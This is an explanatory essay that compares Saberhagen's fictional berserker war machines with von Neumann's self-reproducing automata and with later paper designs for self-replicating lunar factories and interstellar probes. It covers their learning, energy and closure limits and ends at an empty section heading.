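# Von Neumann's self-reproducing automata and the plausibility of Saberhagen's Berserkers

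## The berserker as Saberhagen described it

Berserkers are fictional war machines in a long series of stories and novels by the American writer Fred Saberhagen (1930–2007). An unknown species built them to win an interstellar war. Their makers died long ago, but the machines still follow their one standing order, to destroy all life. The word now also covers any self-replicating machine (one that builds working copies of itself from material around it) that destroys life. Some astronomers have asked whether such machines could explain why we see no other civilisations.

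Roughly a decade before the first berserker story, the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how a machine can build a copy of itself. Saberhagen's berserkers are fairly close to an armed version of von Neumann's automaton in the later series, but hardly resemble it in the first story.

### A machine that wears out

The first berserker appeared in the short story "Fortress Ship", published in the magazine *If* in January 1963. The story was retitled "Without a Thought" in the 1967 collection *Berserker*, according to the entry *Berserkers* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. *Without a Thought* (1963) describes a lone ship "not much smaller in cross section than New Jersey", with holes in it the size of Manhattan. It has just spent two days turning the surface of a colonised planet into dust and steam. Two small human ships hold it at bay while they wait for a third, because their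 crews know from experience that only three ships attacking together have a chance.

Nothing in the story copies itself. The machine is one of many left over from the same war, and it is getting weaker; a thousand years earlier it would have beaten such opponents easily. In *Goodlife*, which followed in December 1963, the berserker's onboard repair machines have never rebuilt a damaged area fifty miles deep, because battle damage builds up faster than they can repair it. *Stone Place*, from March 1965, has a fleet of three hundred, all with old damage beneath the surface after fifty thousand years of fighting. The human fleet destroys about 90 of them, and another 176 are captured or wreck themselves. About thirty escape, but they can't replace the lost machines because they can only repair themselves.

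In *The Berserker Story*, Saberhagen (1977) recalls that the editor Frederik Pohl read "Stone Place" and worried that the series was over. The series could continue because "in their secret automated bases" the machines can repair and improve themselves and "add to their numbers by new construction". Saberhagen treats this ability as established by 1977 but does not say which story introduced it, and the earliest one remains uncertain. It may well be later than "Stone Place", where the victors still hope that the captured hulks will help them find out where berserkers come from.

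According to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, berserkers do not replicate at all; immense automated shipyards build them. In his essay, Saberhagen gives the bases the power to build berserkers but leaves open whether a base can also build another base. The whole system is a self-replicating machine in von Neumann's sense only if it can. A shipyard that builds one warship a year has made ten after ten years, but if it and every new yard each built another shipyard every year, there would be 1,024 shipyards in the same time.

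There is no sign that Saberhagen had von Neumann in mind. By Saberhagen's account, the series began with an idea for a checkers-playing computer made of a game board, small boxes and coloured beads. Saberhagen was well into writing that story in the early summer of 1962 before noticing that it still lacked a villain, and more or less improvised the berserker's description. Saberhagen (1980), in *The Berserker Series*, tells the same history more briefly, and neither account mentions von Neumann. Saberhagen names only one forerunner, Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense" (1948), which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also lists. That story also features a doomsday machine left over from an old war, with orders to wipe out organic life.

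### The computer made of boxes and beads

The bead computer is the only device in the first story that a reader could build. The berserker has a beam that stops human and electronic brains from planning. To test the beam, the berserker proposes a simplified game of checkers by radio and watches for signs of learning. Del Murray, the pilot under the beam, has an animal called Newton that is immune but cannot learn a game. Murray solves this with the bead computer, a set of boxes that does the learning.

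Newton uses a couple of hundred boxes. Each lid has a diagram of one position that Newton might face, with a coloured arrow for every possible move, and each box starts with six beads of each arrow's colour. On each turn, Newton finds the box that matches the board, draws a bead without looking, makes the move of that colour and leaves the bead out until the game ends. If Newton loses, Newton throws away all the beads drawn during the game. Otherwise, Newton returns them to their boxes.

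If a box has two arrows, and the orange move always loses while the blue move always leads to a draw, then blue beads always return to the box and orange beads never do.

| Orange beads left | Blue beads left | Chance of the losing move | Average visits until the next orange bead goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 50% | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 45% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 33% | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 25% | 4 |
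| 1 | 6 | 14% | 7 |
| 0 | 6 | 0% | – |

After about 21 visits, on average, the box makes only the right move. Nothing in it has understood anything about checkers.

In practice, a good move can be followed by a bad one. Murray's rule throws away the beads for both, so the early boxes lose sound moves along with unsound ones until the later boxes have improved. The British researcher Donald Michie had considered this problem. He argued that the more recent a choice, the greater its probable share of the blame, and described MENACE, a matchbox machine for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) built on that principle (Michie, 1963).

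The story also gives Newton too little time to learn, although the method itself works. If each of two hundred boxes held one bad colour, there would be 1,200 bad beads to remove. A lost game removes one bead per move, perhaps four in all, so removing every bad bead would take at least 300 losses. The beam runs for about two hours at a stretch, which would leave 24 seconds a game. Newton would not need to clear every box, since a competent opponent steers play into a fraction of the possible positions. But Saberhagen narrates only about seven losses before the draws become steady, and seven losses can clear at most one bad colour from any one box.

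The dates suggest that Saberhagen could have taken the idea from Michie. Scroggs (2015) dates the original MENACE to 1961 and gives it 304 matchboxes, one for each position it could meet. Martin Gardner then described a matchbox machine for hexapawn, a game with six pawns on a three-by-three board, in the March 1962 issue of *Scientific American*, a few months before Saberhagen wrote his story in Chicago. The details suggest Gardner as the source more than Michie. MENACE always moves first, whereas Gardner's machine, like Newton, always moves second. MENACE also gains beads when it wins, according to the University of Göttingen, while Murray's boxes only lose them. Gardner's machine also only lost beads, although the player removed just the one behind the last losing move, according to the blog brainwagon (2011). Murray, who lives in the future, says the basic idea is a couple of centuries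 old, which sounds like a reference to something already in print when Saberhagen was writing. A debt to Gardner is likely but unproven, since Saberhagen credits nobody in either essay.

The boxes show that a machine can improve at a contest by trial and error with no mind behind it, so the idea of an "unconscious war against life", in Saberhagen's phrase, is coherent. But the method works only when the choices are few enough to list one by one, as Michie noted. Murray says much the same after the battle, when he is glad that the berserker had not asked for chess. A machine that fights across a galaxy cannot have a box for every situation, so it needs some way to apply what it learned in one situation to another.

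### Why a war machine would toss a coin

Berserkers counter clever opponents by being unpredictable. In the first story, people only believe that the decay of atoms in a block of some long-lived isotope determines the machine's tactics. In *Goodlife* the block does exist, near the centre of the hull, and its decay determines which colony or transport the machine attacks next. The physics is sound, because nobody can predict when a given radioactive atom will decay, and quantum theory contains no hidden schedule to discover.

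Randomness helps a berserker even in a simple case where it can strike planet A or planet B and the defenders have one fleet, which can guard only one of them. If the berserker follows a deterministic rule, however intricate, defenders who work out the rule can guard the right planet every time. If it instead uses the random decay of an atom to choose, with even odds, it will find an unguarded planet half the time whatever the defenders do, even if they steal its plans, copy its brain or run a faster computer.

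That guarantee also keeps the berserker from exploiting a mistake. If the defenders always guard A, a berserker that noticed would strike B and succeed every time, while one that keeps tossing its coin still succeeds only half the time. Even odds are also wrong when the targets differ in value. Suppose A holds three times as many people as B. An attacker that must assume the enemy knows its odds does best by striking A only one time in four. It then kills, on average, three-quarters of planet B's population whichever planet the fleet guards, while with a fair coin the average could be as low as half. So the berserker has to calculate the odds for each move and then use the isotope to choose according to them. When one move wins no matter what the enemy does, the berserker should always make that move.

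Saberhagen's berserker seems to get this last part wrong. Early in the story, while Murray sits helpless under the beam, it holds off "when success would have been certain". Saberhagen suggests that either Newton's flying fooled it or it was avoiding predictability "at almost any cost". If the second is right, the machine is randomising where it has no reason to. Roger Zelazny kept the flaw in a 1985 story for a shared anthology, in which, according to the review blog Where There Had Been Darkness (2011), berserkers never blunder but sometimes make random choices that are as bad as blunders. A better-designed berserker would keep the isotope without this weakness, so people could not rely on it to win, as they do in the stories.

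### Two days to kill a planet

The firepower is a different matter. Saberhagen gives no energy figures, so what follows is a rough independent estimate from standard physical constants.

If the planet has an ocean like Earth's, it holds about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water. Heating a kilogram from near freezing and boiling it away takes about 2.6 million joules, so the whole ocean would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. Spread over two days, that is 2 × 10²² watts, more than a hundred thousand times the sunlight that falls on Earth. The estimate is low because it leaves out the pulverised rock.

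A berserker could carry enough fuel. Fusing about six billion tonnes of hydrogen into helium would supply the energy it needs. A sphere whose cross-section has the area of New Jersey is 170 kilometres across, and that much liquid hydrogen would fill roughly one thirty-thousandth of its volume.

The obstacle is heat, because no engine or beam weapon is perfectly efficient, and a ship in a vacuum can shed waste heat only by radiating it or ejecting hot material. If 1 per cent of the energy stayed behind as heat, the hull would have to radiate 2 × 10²⁰ watts. A surface radiates a power of σAT⁴, where A is its area, T its absolute temperature and σ a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in SI units). A hull of 9 × 10¹⁰ square metres would therefore have to be at about 14,000 kelvin, while the surface of the Sun is at about 5,800 and tungsten melts at 3,700. Even a tungsten hull would melt unless less than one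 part in twenty thousand of the energy became waste heat.

Berserkers carry missiles, and bombs would avoid this problem because they release their heat at the target, not in the ship. But the largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet 50-megaton device of 1961, released about 2 × 10¹⁷ joules. Boiling the ocean would take a hundred thousand bombs of that size every second for two days.

The two-day attack is therefore far beyond anything like known engineering. But a ship whose hull glowed at a tolerable 1,000 kelvin, with the same 1 per cent loss, could boil away the ocean in about 230 years, and a hundred such ships could do it in a little over two. Killing a civilisation, or nearly everything else on a planet's surface, would take far less than boiling the ocean. A realistic berserker could make up for its lower power by taking longer or by copying itself to increase its numbers.

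Berserkers and human ships can also travel faster than light, or "C-plus", by leaving normal space. No known physics allows this. At a tenth of the speed of light, far faster than any spacecraft has yet flown, the trip from the Sun to the nearest star would take over forty years.

### What a slower berserker would need

Without the beam that scrambles minds, the two-day bombardment and the faster-than-light drive, a berserker is a slow machine with an order to kill and a great deal of time. Whether such a machine could exist depends on whether it could copy itself, live off raw material and spread between the stars at speeds that physics permits. It would have to copy its factories as well as its warships. It would need to use raw material because a base that depends on parts from its makers stops working when they die, and Saberhagen doesn't explain in his essays where the secret bases get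 their metal.

The last ability, keeping the order intact over many copies, is the easiest to overlook. In the stories the order is very hard to destroy. In Saberhagen's *Some Events At the Templar Radiant* (1979), a scientist wires together the fragments of a wrecked berserker on a laboratory bench, and almost the first thing it says is "Life is to be destroyed." The scientist is not surprised, but reasons that the builders must once have had some way of switching that purpose off, if only to work on their own machines safely. That berserker, though, is a single machine with a single memory, however old. A line of copies has to pass the order on every time it builds, and could introduce an error each time.

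## Von Neumann's proof that a machine can copy itself

Von Neumann proved that a machine can build another exactly like itself, which can then do the same. He gave the argument in December 1949, in the last of five lectures at the University of Illinois, and began a more rigorous version in 1952. Both appeared in his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), nine years after his death. The editor, Arthur Burks, reconstructed the lectures from a bad typescript and listeners' notes, so their wording is partly Burks's. In this work, an automaton is any machine that runs by itself according to fixed rules.

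### Why copying looks impossible

Von Neumann started from two observations that both seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it and the means to carry that description out. Each generation of machines should therefore be simpler than the one before, until the last can build nothing. The second is that living things routinely produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and simple organisms have evolved into far more complicated ones.

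In the 1952 manuscript, von Neumann calculated how many cells a machine's description of itself would need. Suppose the machine is a pattern that fills a 100-by-100 rectangle on a grid. The description has to list the state of all 10,000 cells, with a separator after each, as well as the rectangle's size and position. In von Neumann's notation that takes at least 20,012 cells, so the description cannot fit inside the machine. If the description is outside the rectangle but counts as part of the machine, it seems to need describing too, and so on without end.

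### Builder, copier, controller and description

His solution was to use the description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy without interpreting it. The machine has three working parts:

- The builder, A, is a universal constructor. Given the description of any machine X, written φ(X), it collects the necessary parts and assembles X.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description it receives.
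- The controller, C, switches the other two on and off.

When the machine receives φ(X), C first makes B copy the description. C then makes A build X from one of the copies, which A uses up in the process. Finally, C attaches a remaining copy to X and separates the pair, written X + φ(X), from the machine.

Now let X be the machine itself, A + B + C. Given its own description, φ(A + B + C), the machine produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), a copy of both itself and the description.

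There is no endless regress because the description covers only A, B and C, not itself. The copier makes a copy of the description for the new machine, and a copier of fixed size can duplicate a description of any length, just as a small photocopier can copy a long book.

Von Neumann argued that the proof is not circular, even though C helps to build a machine that includes C, because he had specified A, B and C completely, for any X, before choosing a particular X. Similarly, someone can design a photocopier without knowing what people will copy, and it will still work when they copy its own blueprint.

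Von Neumann had two objections to a machine that copies itself by examining its own body instead of working from a description. In 1949 he argued that the parts of a body connect in all directions, which makes it hard to keep track of the ones already listed, while a description can be a single line of symbols. By 1952 he had a better objection. The machine has to stimulate a working part to find out what it is, and that may change other parts it has not yet examined. He suspected that the attempt would end in a logical paradox. This was too pessimistic as a general rule, because *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* (Sipper, 1998) describes small patterns that copy themselves by self-inspection, although they are far simpler than von Neumann's machine.

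Biologists later found that living cells use nearly the same scheme. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, match the builder to the ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA. The controller corresponds to the molecules that switch genes on and off, and the description to the DNA. The match is imperfect, but bacteria are good evidence that the scheme works physically as well as in theory.

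### Two copies or three

The procedure described in the lecture leaves the parent in a poor state. B uses up the original description while copying it. Burks worked through the steps and found that the result depends on how many copies B makes. In the table, M stands for A + B + C and φ for its description.

| Stage | B makes two copies | B makes three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M + φ | M + φ |
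| B has copied the description | M + φ + φ | M + φ + φ + φ |
| A has built a new M from one copy | M + M + φ | M + M + φ + φ |
| C has joined and separated the machines | M, and M + φ | M + φ, and M + φ |

With two copies of the description, the parent gives its only remaining copy to the child and cannot reproduce again. After ten generations there are eleven machines, and only the newest can build another. With three copies, both parent and child can reproduce, so the number of machines doubles each generation. Saberhagen's shipyards would multiply the same way if they could build more shipyards.

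Doubling cannot go on forever, even with unlimited parts, because the machines run out of room. On a flat grid where nothing moves faster than one cell per step, anything that starts in one cell can reach at most 2t² + 2t + 1 cells after t steps. In the long run, the population can therefore grow no faster than the square of the elapsed time. In three dimensions the limit is the cube, according to *Self-replication*, a post on the mathematics blog cp4space.

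### The payload can change while copying goes on

Von Neumann noticed that the description can also include any other machine, D, as a payload. A + B + C with the description φ(A + B + C + D) produces (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D), so every later generation also has D. Without D, the machine only makes copies of itself, and the only threat it poses is that it will use up its supply of parts.

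He used D to explain what separates real self-reproduction from the growth of a crystal, which also makes more of itself. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) gives the example of red dye spreading through water, which nobody would call a self-replicating organism. Von Neumann's proposal was to require that the machine can also pass on changes. He then considered what happens if one element, anywhere in the machine or its description, changes at random:

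- A change in the working parts A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. The controller may no longer start the builder, for instance.
- A change in the description of A, B or C leaves the parent working, but its child is faulty and, according to von Neumann, sterile.
- A change in the description of D gives the child a different payload, D′, and the child passes D′ on to its own offspring.

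He must have meant the second of these as a rule of thumb, since a slightly longer girder in the builder might make no difference. Under this scheme, the offspring also don't inherit damage to D itself. A berserker with a broken gun builds offspring with working guns, because it follows the description instead of copying its own gun.

Von Neumann never wrote about armed machines, so applying his proof to berserkers is inference. The weapons, the rules for recognising a target, the order to destroy life and any safeguard that protects the builders all belong to D. A, B and C need none of them to make copies. A berserker therefore reproduces as well as before if its description changes from "destroy all life" to "destroy all life except birds", or loses the instruction to spare its makers.

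Some changes to the description would even help a berserker reproduce. Suppose the weapons account for half of a berserker's parts, and building time is proportional to the number of parts. A berserker whose description has lost the weapons then reproduces twice as fast. In the time one armed machine becomes 1,024, one unarmed machine becomes about a million. Unless the weapons made up for this, perhaps by keeping enemies away from the factories, unarmed machines would come to outnumber armed ones.

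The builders could prevent much of this by making copying depend on the payload. For example, the controller could compare the order with a reference version and start the builder only if the two match. Von Neumann's scheme allows such a check but doesn't include one, and Saberhagen's single unchanging order requires something like it.

Von Neumann also saw no difficulty in adding devices that rewrite the description of D based on the machine's experience. A berserker could then pass on tactics it had learned, as if Murray had handed his boxes to the next player with the bad beads already removed. These devices would also give the order another way to change.

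### Parts floating in a container

Von Neumann wanted to show his scheme working with a clearly defined world and set of parts. The parts could be neither too large nor too small. If a part is already as capable as a whole organism, there is nothing left to explain, and if the parts are single atoms, the problem becomes one of chemistry.

His first attempt, which Burks called the kinematic model, has a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. In talks to friends in June 1948, von Neumann described eight kinds:

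- Three are switches. One passes on a signal if either of its inputs is active, another only if both are, and another if the first is active and the second is not.
- One produces signals.
- One is a rigid girder.
- One welds parts together, and one cuts them apart.
- One is a muscle, which shrinks to zero length when it receives a signal.

The machine identifies a part by touching it and sending it a signal. A switch passes the signal on, a muscle contracts, and a girder does nothing. To join two girders, the machine connects them with one muscle and uses a second to connect the joint to a welder. Both muscles contract, pulling the girders and the welder together. The welder then fuses the joint, and the muscles return to their original length. The description can also be a chain of girders, with a side girder attached for each 1 and none for each 0.

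Von Neumann never completed this design. Burks pieced together the list of parts from the notes and memories of people who had been present, and he doubted that von Neumann had settled on that list.

### A grid with 29 states

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested replacing the floating parts with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change step by step according to the same rule. Von Neumann chose square cells with 29 possible states. A cell's next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours, so the rule has to cover 29⁵ combinations, or about 20.5 million.

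One of the 29 states is blank. In the others, a cell carries signals in a particular direction, combines or splits them, or is partway through changing from blank into something else. A machine in this world is a pattern of cells. It builds another machine by sending carefully timed pulses down an arm made of two parallel lines. The arm reaches across an empty rectangle and then withdraws row by row, leaving each cell in the state that the description requires. The new cells are all dormant at first, so the finished part of the machine cannot interfere with the part still under construction. A last pulse starts the new machine.

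Von Neumann worked on the design for about a year from the autumn of 1952 and stopped before quite finishing the unit that reads the description. The manuscript contained many errors, but Burks found that all of them could be corrected. He showed in the 1966 book how to finish the design, and he credited James Thatcher with a complete version of the constructor.

No computer of the 1950s could have run von Neumann's design. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, cites John Kemeny's 1955 estimate that a single machine and its description would need about 200,000 cells. Sipper found published estimates as low as 50,000.

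Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili produced the first working version in 1994. Pesavento explains in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995) that they added three states, making 32, so that two signals could cross. Wires on a flat grid cannot pass over each other, so von Neumann had sent coded signals down one shared channel and used decoders to separate them. The extra states made that channel unnecessary and the machine much smaller.

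Crossing signals is difficult because a self-replicating machine must be able to build whatever device it uses to do so. *Constructibility of signal-crossing solutions in von Neumann 29-state cellular automata* (2005) reports that two of the three solutions published for the original 29 states are difficult to construct.

Pesavento demonstrated the machine by giving it the description of a small loop, which it built in 449,127 steps. He did not show the machine copying itself, because its own description was so long that a full copy would have taken about 63 billion steps, or two years at a thousand steps a second.

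Golly, a free program for running cellular automata, includes a complete self-replicating machine in von Neumann's original 29 states. By skipping repeated work, it can now simulate the machine copying itself in minutes. William Buckley and Adam P. Goucher, who writes the blog cp4space, have since drastically shortened the description the machine needs to copy itself.

| Version | States per cell | Cells in the machine | Cells in the description |
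|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny's estimate, 1955 | 29 | about 200,000 in total | |
| Pesavento and Nobili, 1995 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 |
| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 |
| Goucher and Buckley, 2012 | 32 | 3,957 | 8,920 |

Kemeny's estimate for the 29-state machine was right to within a factor of two. Computers have now run self-copying machines, which von Neumann could only argue were possible, so the logic of self-copying is no longer in doubt.

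### How complicated such a machine has to be

Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, while those above it can build their equals or better, in a process that can become "explosive". He guessed that a machine made from one or two dozen kinds of simple parts would need millions of parts to reach this minimum, but admitted he had no good estimate.

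The smallest machine in the table has fewer than 13,000 cells, including its description, so his guess looks too high. The comparison is loose, though, because a cell in the grid never breaks, needs no power and already contains the whole 32-state rule, while a girder has no built-in behavior.

A machine that only copies itself can be far simpler than von Neumann's. Sipper describes an 86-cell loop that Christopher Langton designed in 1984 only to replicate, and later versions with as few as five cells. These loops cannot follow the description of another machine, so they cannot carry a payload. A berserker needs more than a loop but probably less than von Neumann's design, since it only has to build berserkers, not every possible machine. Freitas and Merkle quote Barry McMullin, who calls universal construction "absurdly overkill" if self-replication is the only aim.

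### When two machines collide

Section 1.7.3 of the 1966 book describes how constructed automata can come into conflict over space. Moving a pattern across the grid takes about as much work as reproducing it, so each machine is more or less stuck where its parent built it. A machine that tries to build where another already stands may cause unforeseeable malfunctions. Von Neumann observed that natural organisms collide too, but have more room for manoeuvre because they can move.

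He did not discuss weapons or tactics. In the next section he added that such conflicts might drive natural selection among the machines, under conditions that would be complicated but "deserve study". He did not develop the idea further.

However, the grid does contain the means of attack. Signals come in two kinds, ordinary and special, and a pulse of one kind blanks a cell that carries the other. Von Neumann needed this so that the arm could erase its own track as it withdrew. Burks also showed that a self-copying machine can include a universal computer, which can do any calculation that any other computer can. A payload could therefore consist of a second arm and a computer that aims it at other machines. So a berserker of sorts seems possible in von Neumann's grid, although he never designed one and nothing in the grid counts as alive.

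### What the proof leaves out

Nothing in either model needs fuel. Von Neumann meant to ignore energy at first and perhaps add a battery later as another kind of part. The kinematic model also ignores force, so a muscle can pull any load. Cells in the grid change state without using energy.

The machine also does not repair itself. Pesavento gives its lack of fault tolerance as one reason why it is a poor model of a living thing. Von Neumann had spent part of his previous lecture on this problem. By his rough figures, a human brain has ten billion nerve cells that each fire ten times a second for sixty years. If a single misfire could kill, the chance of one each time a cell fired would have to be below one in 2 × 10²⁰. He doubted that nerve cells were nearly that reliable, and concluded that organisms must survive by working around their errors. To last through fifty thousand years of war,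 a berserker's brain of the same size would need to be another eight hundred times more reliable, or work around its errors too. Von Neumann planned a model of self-reproduction in which chance played a part, but is not known to have left any work on it.

The proof's largest omission is how the parts are made. Von Neumann said that by taking the parts as given he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and that it might be the more important half. His builder floats among finished switches, muscles and girders. A berserker in an asteroid belt would find only rock, metal and ice, and would have to make every part before it could assemble a copy of itself.

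## Designs for machines that build themselves from raw material

Engineers have worked out on paper how a machine might make its own parts, which is the half of the problem that von Neumann set aside. The difficulty depends on what the machine starts with. A NASA team that met in the summer of 1980 imagined a row of robots, each complete except for a fuse, in which the first robot reproduces by plugging a fuse into its neighbour. At the other extreme, a machine would have to build its copy from a hot gas of separate atoms. Von Neumann's automaton is closer to the row of robots, while a berserker among the asteroids would be closer to the gas.

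### A factory that grows from a seed

*1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) presents two designs for a factory meant to need only lunar soil and sunlight. One starts with a seed of 100 tonnes, roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Over one working year, robots unpack the seed into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots then dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc. A chemical plant sorts the minerals and extracts the elements with hydrofluoric acid. Other machines cast parts from metal and basalt and trim them with lasers, and assembly robots put the parts together. Paving robots melt soil into slabs so that the disc can expand.

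| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical plant | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Roof of solar cells | 22 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The team picked 100 tonnes and a copying time of one working year as trial values, then made a loose check that its estimates allowed them. The seed needs between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts. About 15 megawatts of sunlight falls on a disc that size, and solar cells that are 15 per cent efficient, the figure the team used in its other design, would turn that into 2.3 megawatts of electricity. So the factory can power itself only if its real needs are near the low end of the range.

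In the team's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. If each factory builds one copy per working year, there are 512 factories after twenty calendar years. If every finished factory immediately helps build the next copy, the number grows by a factor of about 2.72 per working year instead of 2, for the same reason that continuous compounding yields more than annual compounding. The team's projection that the factories could match all of human industry after 18 years assumes this cooperation and counts only working years. With ordinary doubling, the output would be about 1/280 as large.

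### A probe that builds probes

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) had already sketched a spacecraft that copies itself at the stars it reaches and sends the copies on. It started from Project Daedalus, a British design for an uncrewed ship of 54,500 tonnes that would fly past Barnard's star, six light years away. A self-replicating probe must instead stop to mine material for its copies, and stopping a payload of 1,000 tonnes takes a vehicle of about 107,000 tonnes. Getting that vehicle up to speed raises the launch mass to 10.7 million tonnes, 94 per cent of it fuel.

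The probe accelerates for four years to 12 per cent of the speed of light, coasts for 43 and brakes for another four. It then lands a 443-tonne seed on a moon of a giant planet. The seed takes 500 years to grow into a factory, which completes one new probe every 500 years after that. The first offspring would leave about 1,050 years after its parent did.

This looks cautious for the structure. Each probe contains 560,000 tonnes of material besides fuel, or 1,120 tonnes for each year of building, which about eleven of NASA's lunar factories could produce. Fuel is a bigger problem, because each probe burns six million tonnes of helium-3, a rare form of helium that balloon factories would have to extract from the giant planet's atmosphere. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, uses a figure of one tonne a year for a 100-tonne mining balloon. At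 that rate, 12,000 balloons would have to work for the full 500 years, and together they would weigh about twice as much as the probe's structure.

Freitas warned that the design was "not a set of blueprints"; it had no parts list for the seed, for example. To estimate the seed's composition, Freitas took the materials that American industry consumed in the mid-1970s, dropped some irrelevant ones such as the carbon black in tyres, and scaled the rest down to 443 tonnes. Freitas and Merkle count 84 chemical elements in the resulting inventory. It shows what the probe would have to find, but not how a 443-tonne factory could turn those materials into a starship.

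### Why 96 per cent is not enough

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-replicating system can supply for itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) divided it into three questions about the lunar factory:

- Matter: can the factory make and assemble every part of itself?
- Energy: can it generate enough power, in the right form, to do so?
- Information: can it control the whole process without outside help?

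Matter closure could fail through an endless chain of tools, because each new part may need a new machine, which has parts of its own. Suppose a factory has 10,000 kinds of part, and every two kinds require, on average, one new kind to make them. The factory then needs another 5,000 kinds, then 2,500, and so on, for a total of 20,000. If each kind required at least one new kind, the list would never end. Human industry shows that the list does end, at least with people in the factories, but Freitas and Zachary admitted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be. Barry McMullin also warns, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, that a machine can be "universal" without being able to build itself. For example, a printer that can make any plastic shape can't make its own metal motor.

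The factory also has to find every element it uses. The lunar plains are 13 per cent iron but contain only 14 parts per million of copper. Suppose a 100-tonne factory is half iron and 0.1 per cent copper, and recovers 93 per cent of each element, the rate the NASA team assumed. It would have to process about 410 tonnes of soil to get its 50 tonnes of iron, but about 7,500 tonnes to get its 100 kilograms of copper.

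A berserker would therefore do well to use only a few common elements. The NASA team calculated that a factory with the 84-element mix of American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of its own mass, compared with 45 kilograms for a factory that used 18 elements. Either factory could obtain more than 90 per cent of each kilogram from 14 kilograms of soil or less, so most of the soil would be needed for the small remainder. These calculations cover only elements, and a factory could obtain every element it needs and still be unable to make parts such as ball bearings.

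Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put closure at 90 to 96 per cent. Those factories did not copy themselves, so 96 per cent is probably too high for one that does. At 96 per cent, a 100-tonne factory needs four tonnes of imported parts for each copy. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, and the 1,023 new ones need 4,092 tonnes of imports, about half of them in the last doubling. Freitas and Merkle describe a later volunteer effort to update the NASA design, led by someone who aimed for 99 per cent closure by weight. That would cut the imports to 1,023 tonnes, but two more doublings would bring the total back above 4,000.

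This suits a lunar colony, since sending four tonnes is much cheaper than sending a hundred. But once its makers are dead, a berserker has nobody to send it the missing parts. If it carried 100 tonnes of them at 96 per cent closure, it and its descendants could build only 25 copies in total. It could loot parts from its victims, but then it would depend on the civilisations it was destroying. The earlier paper *Are self replicating machines feasible*, also by Ellery, calls nearly complete closure the most critical issue for self-replication. A berserker would need complete closure, unless it could learn to do without the missing parts.

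### The trouble with electronics

The last few per cent consists of light parts that are hard to make. Freitas and Zachary list microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Electronics look like the biggest problem, because a factory needs a lot of computing to run without people. The NASA team estimated that a full description of the lunar factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. A memory card that weighs less than a gram can now hold that much. But the plants that make such chips are among the most complicated factories ever built, so the lunar factory's computer, though far easier to buy than in 1980, is probably harder to copy.

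Ellery would use the simplest technology that does the job, so that common rock can supply most of the material. The proposed lunar materials include coatings for heated cathodes, which would suit vacuum tubes. A factory could make tubes much more easily than chips, but tubes are bulky. The NASA design needs about 15.5 billion bits just to operate. At one gram of tube per bit, the tubes would have a mass of about 15,500 tonnes, or 155 times that of the whole seed. Magnetic memory would be lighter, though the processor would still need tubes or transistors. So a berserker needs either a chip plant small enough to copy or a way to run on much less computing than NASA expected.

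### Ellery's case and how far the experiments go

Ellery considers large self-replicating probes "more feasible" than microscopic ones, and within reach of human technology fairly soon. The plan begins with a 10-tonne seed on the Moon, which grows to 20 tonnes and produces two more seeds every six months. The population would triple with each cycle, reaching about 1.5 million factories after six and a half years. Ellery's factories would multiply 81-fold in the two years NASA's factory takes to double.

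The six months is an assumption, and the size of the factory is also uncertain. Ellery cites a 2024 conference paper, *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, for these figures, but according to its abstract, the seed grows to 100 tonnes, not 20, before it copies itself.

Each factory needs two megawatts. The NASA team rejected nuclear power as too heavy and too hard to copy, but Ellery prefers it because it works through the lunar night. He suggests adapting the Magnox, an early British reactor that ran on unenriched uranium. The Magnox's materials are fairly simple, but its size is a problem. The first reactor to run on unenriched uranium, Chicago Pile-1 in 1942, took more than 300 tonnes of graphite and over 40 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide just to sustain a chain reaction. Lunar soil contains about 100 parts per million of carbon, so making that much graphite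 would take at least three million tonnes of soil, unless the carbon came from asteroids. Bred fuel could make later reactors smaller, but a 20-tonne factory could hardly contain the first one. A solar array 100 metres square would supply the same power in daylight and looks much easier to copy.

The NASA team proposed a series of progressively harder tests that are useful for ranking experiments. A robot first builds a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy has to do the same. Later the robot gets only metal bars and sheets, and in the end only soil. The team cites early work on the first stage, simple devices from the 1950s that copied themselves in specially prepared surroundings. Freitas and Zachary report that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant in 1980 where robots would build robots, with 100 people supervising.

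Ellery cites two papers from 2024 on extracting silica, alumina and aluminium from imitation lunar soil. Extraction gives a factory some of its raw materials, but the factory must still turn the aluminium into a motor and the silica into a working circuit. As of October 2025, Ellery still described self-replication as a "near-term capability" rather than an existing one.

### When each copy is a little worse

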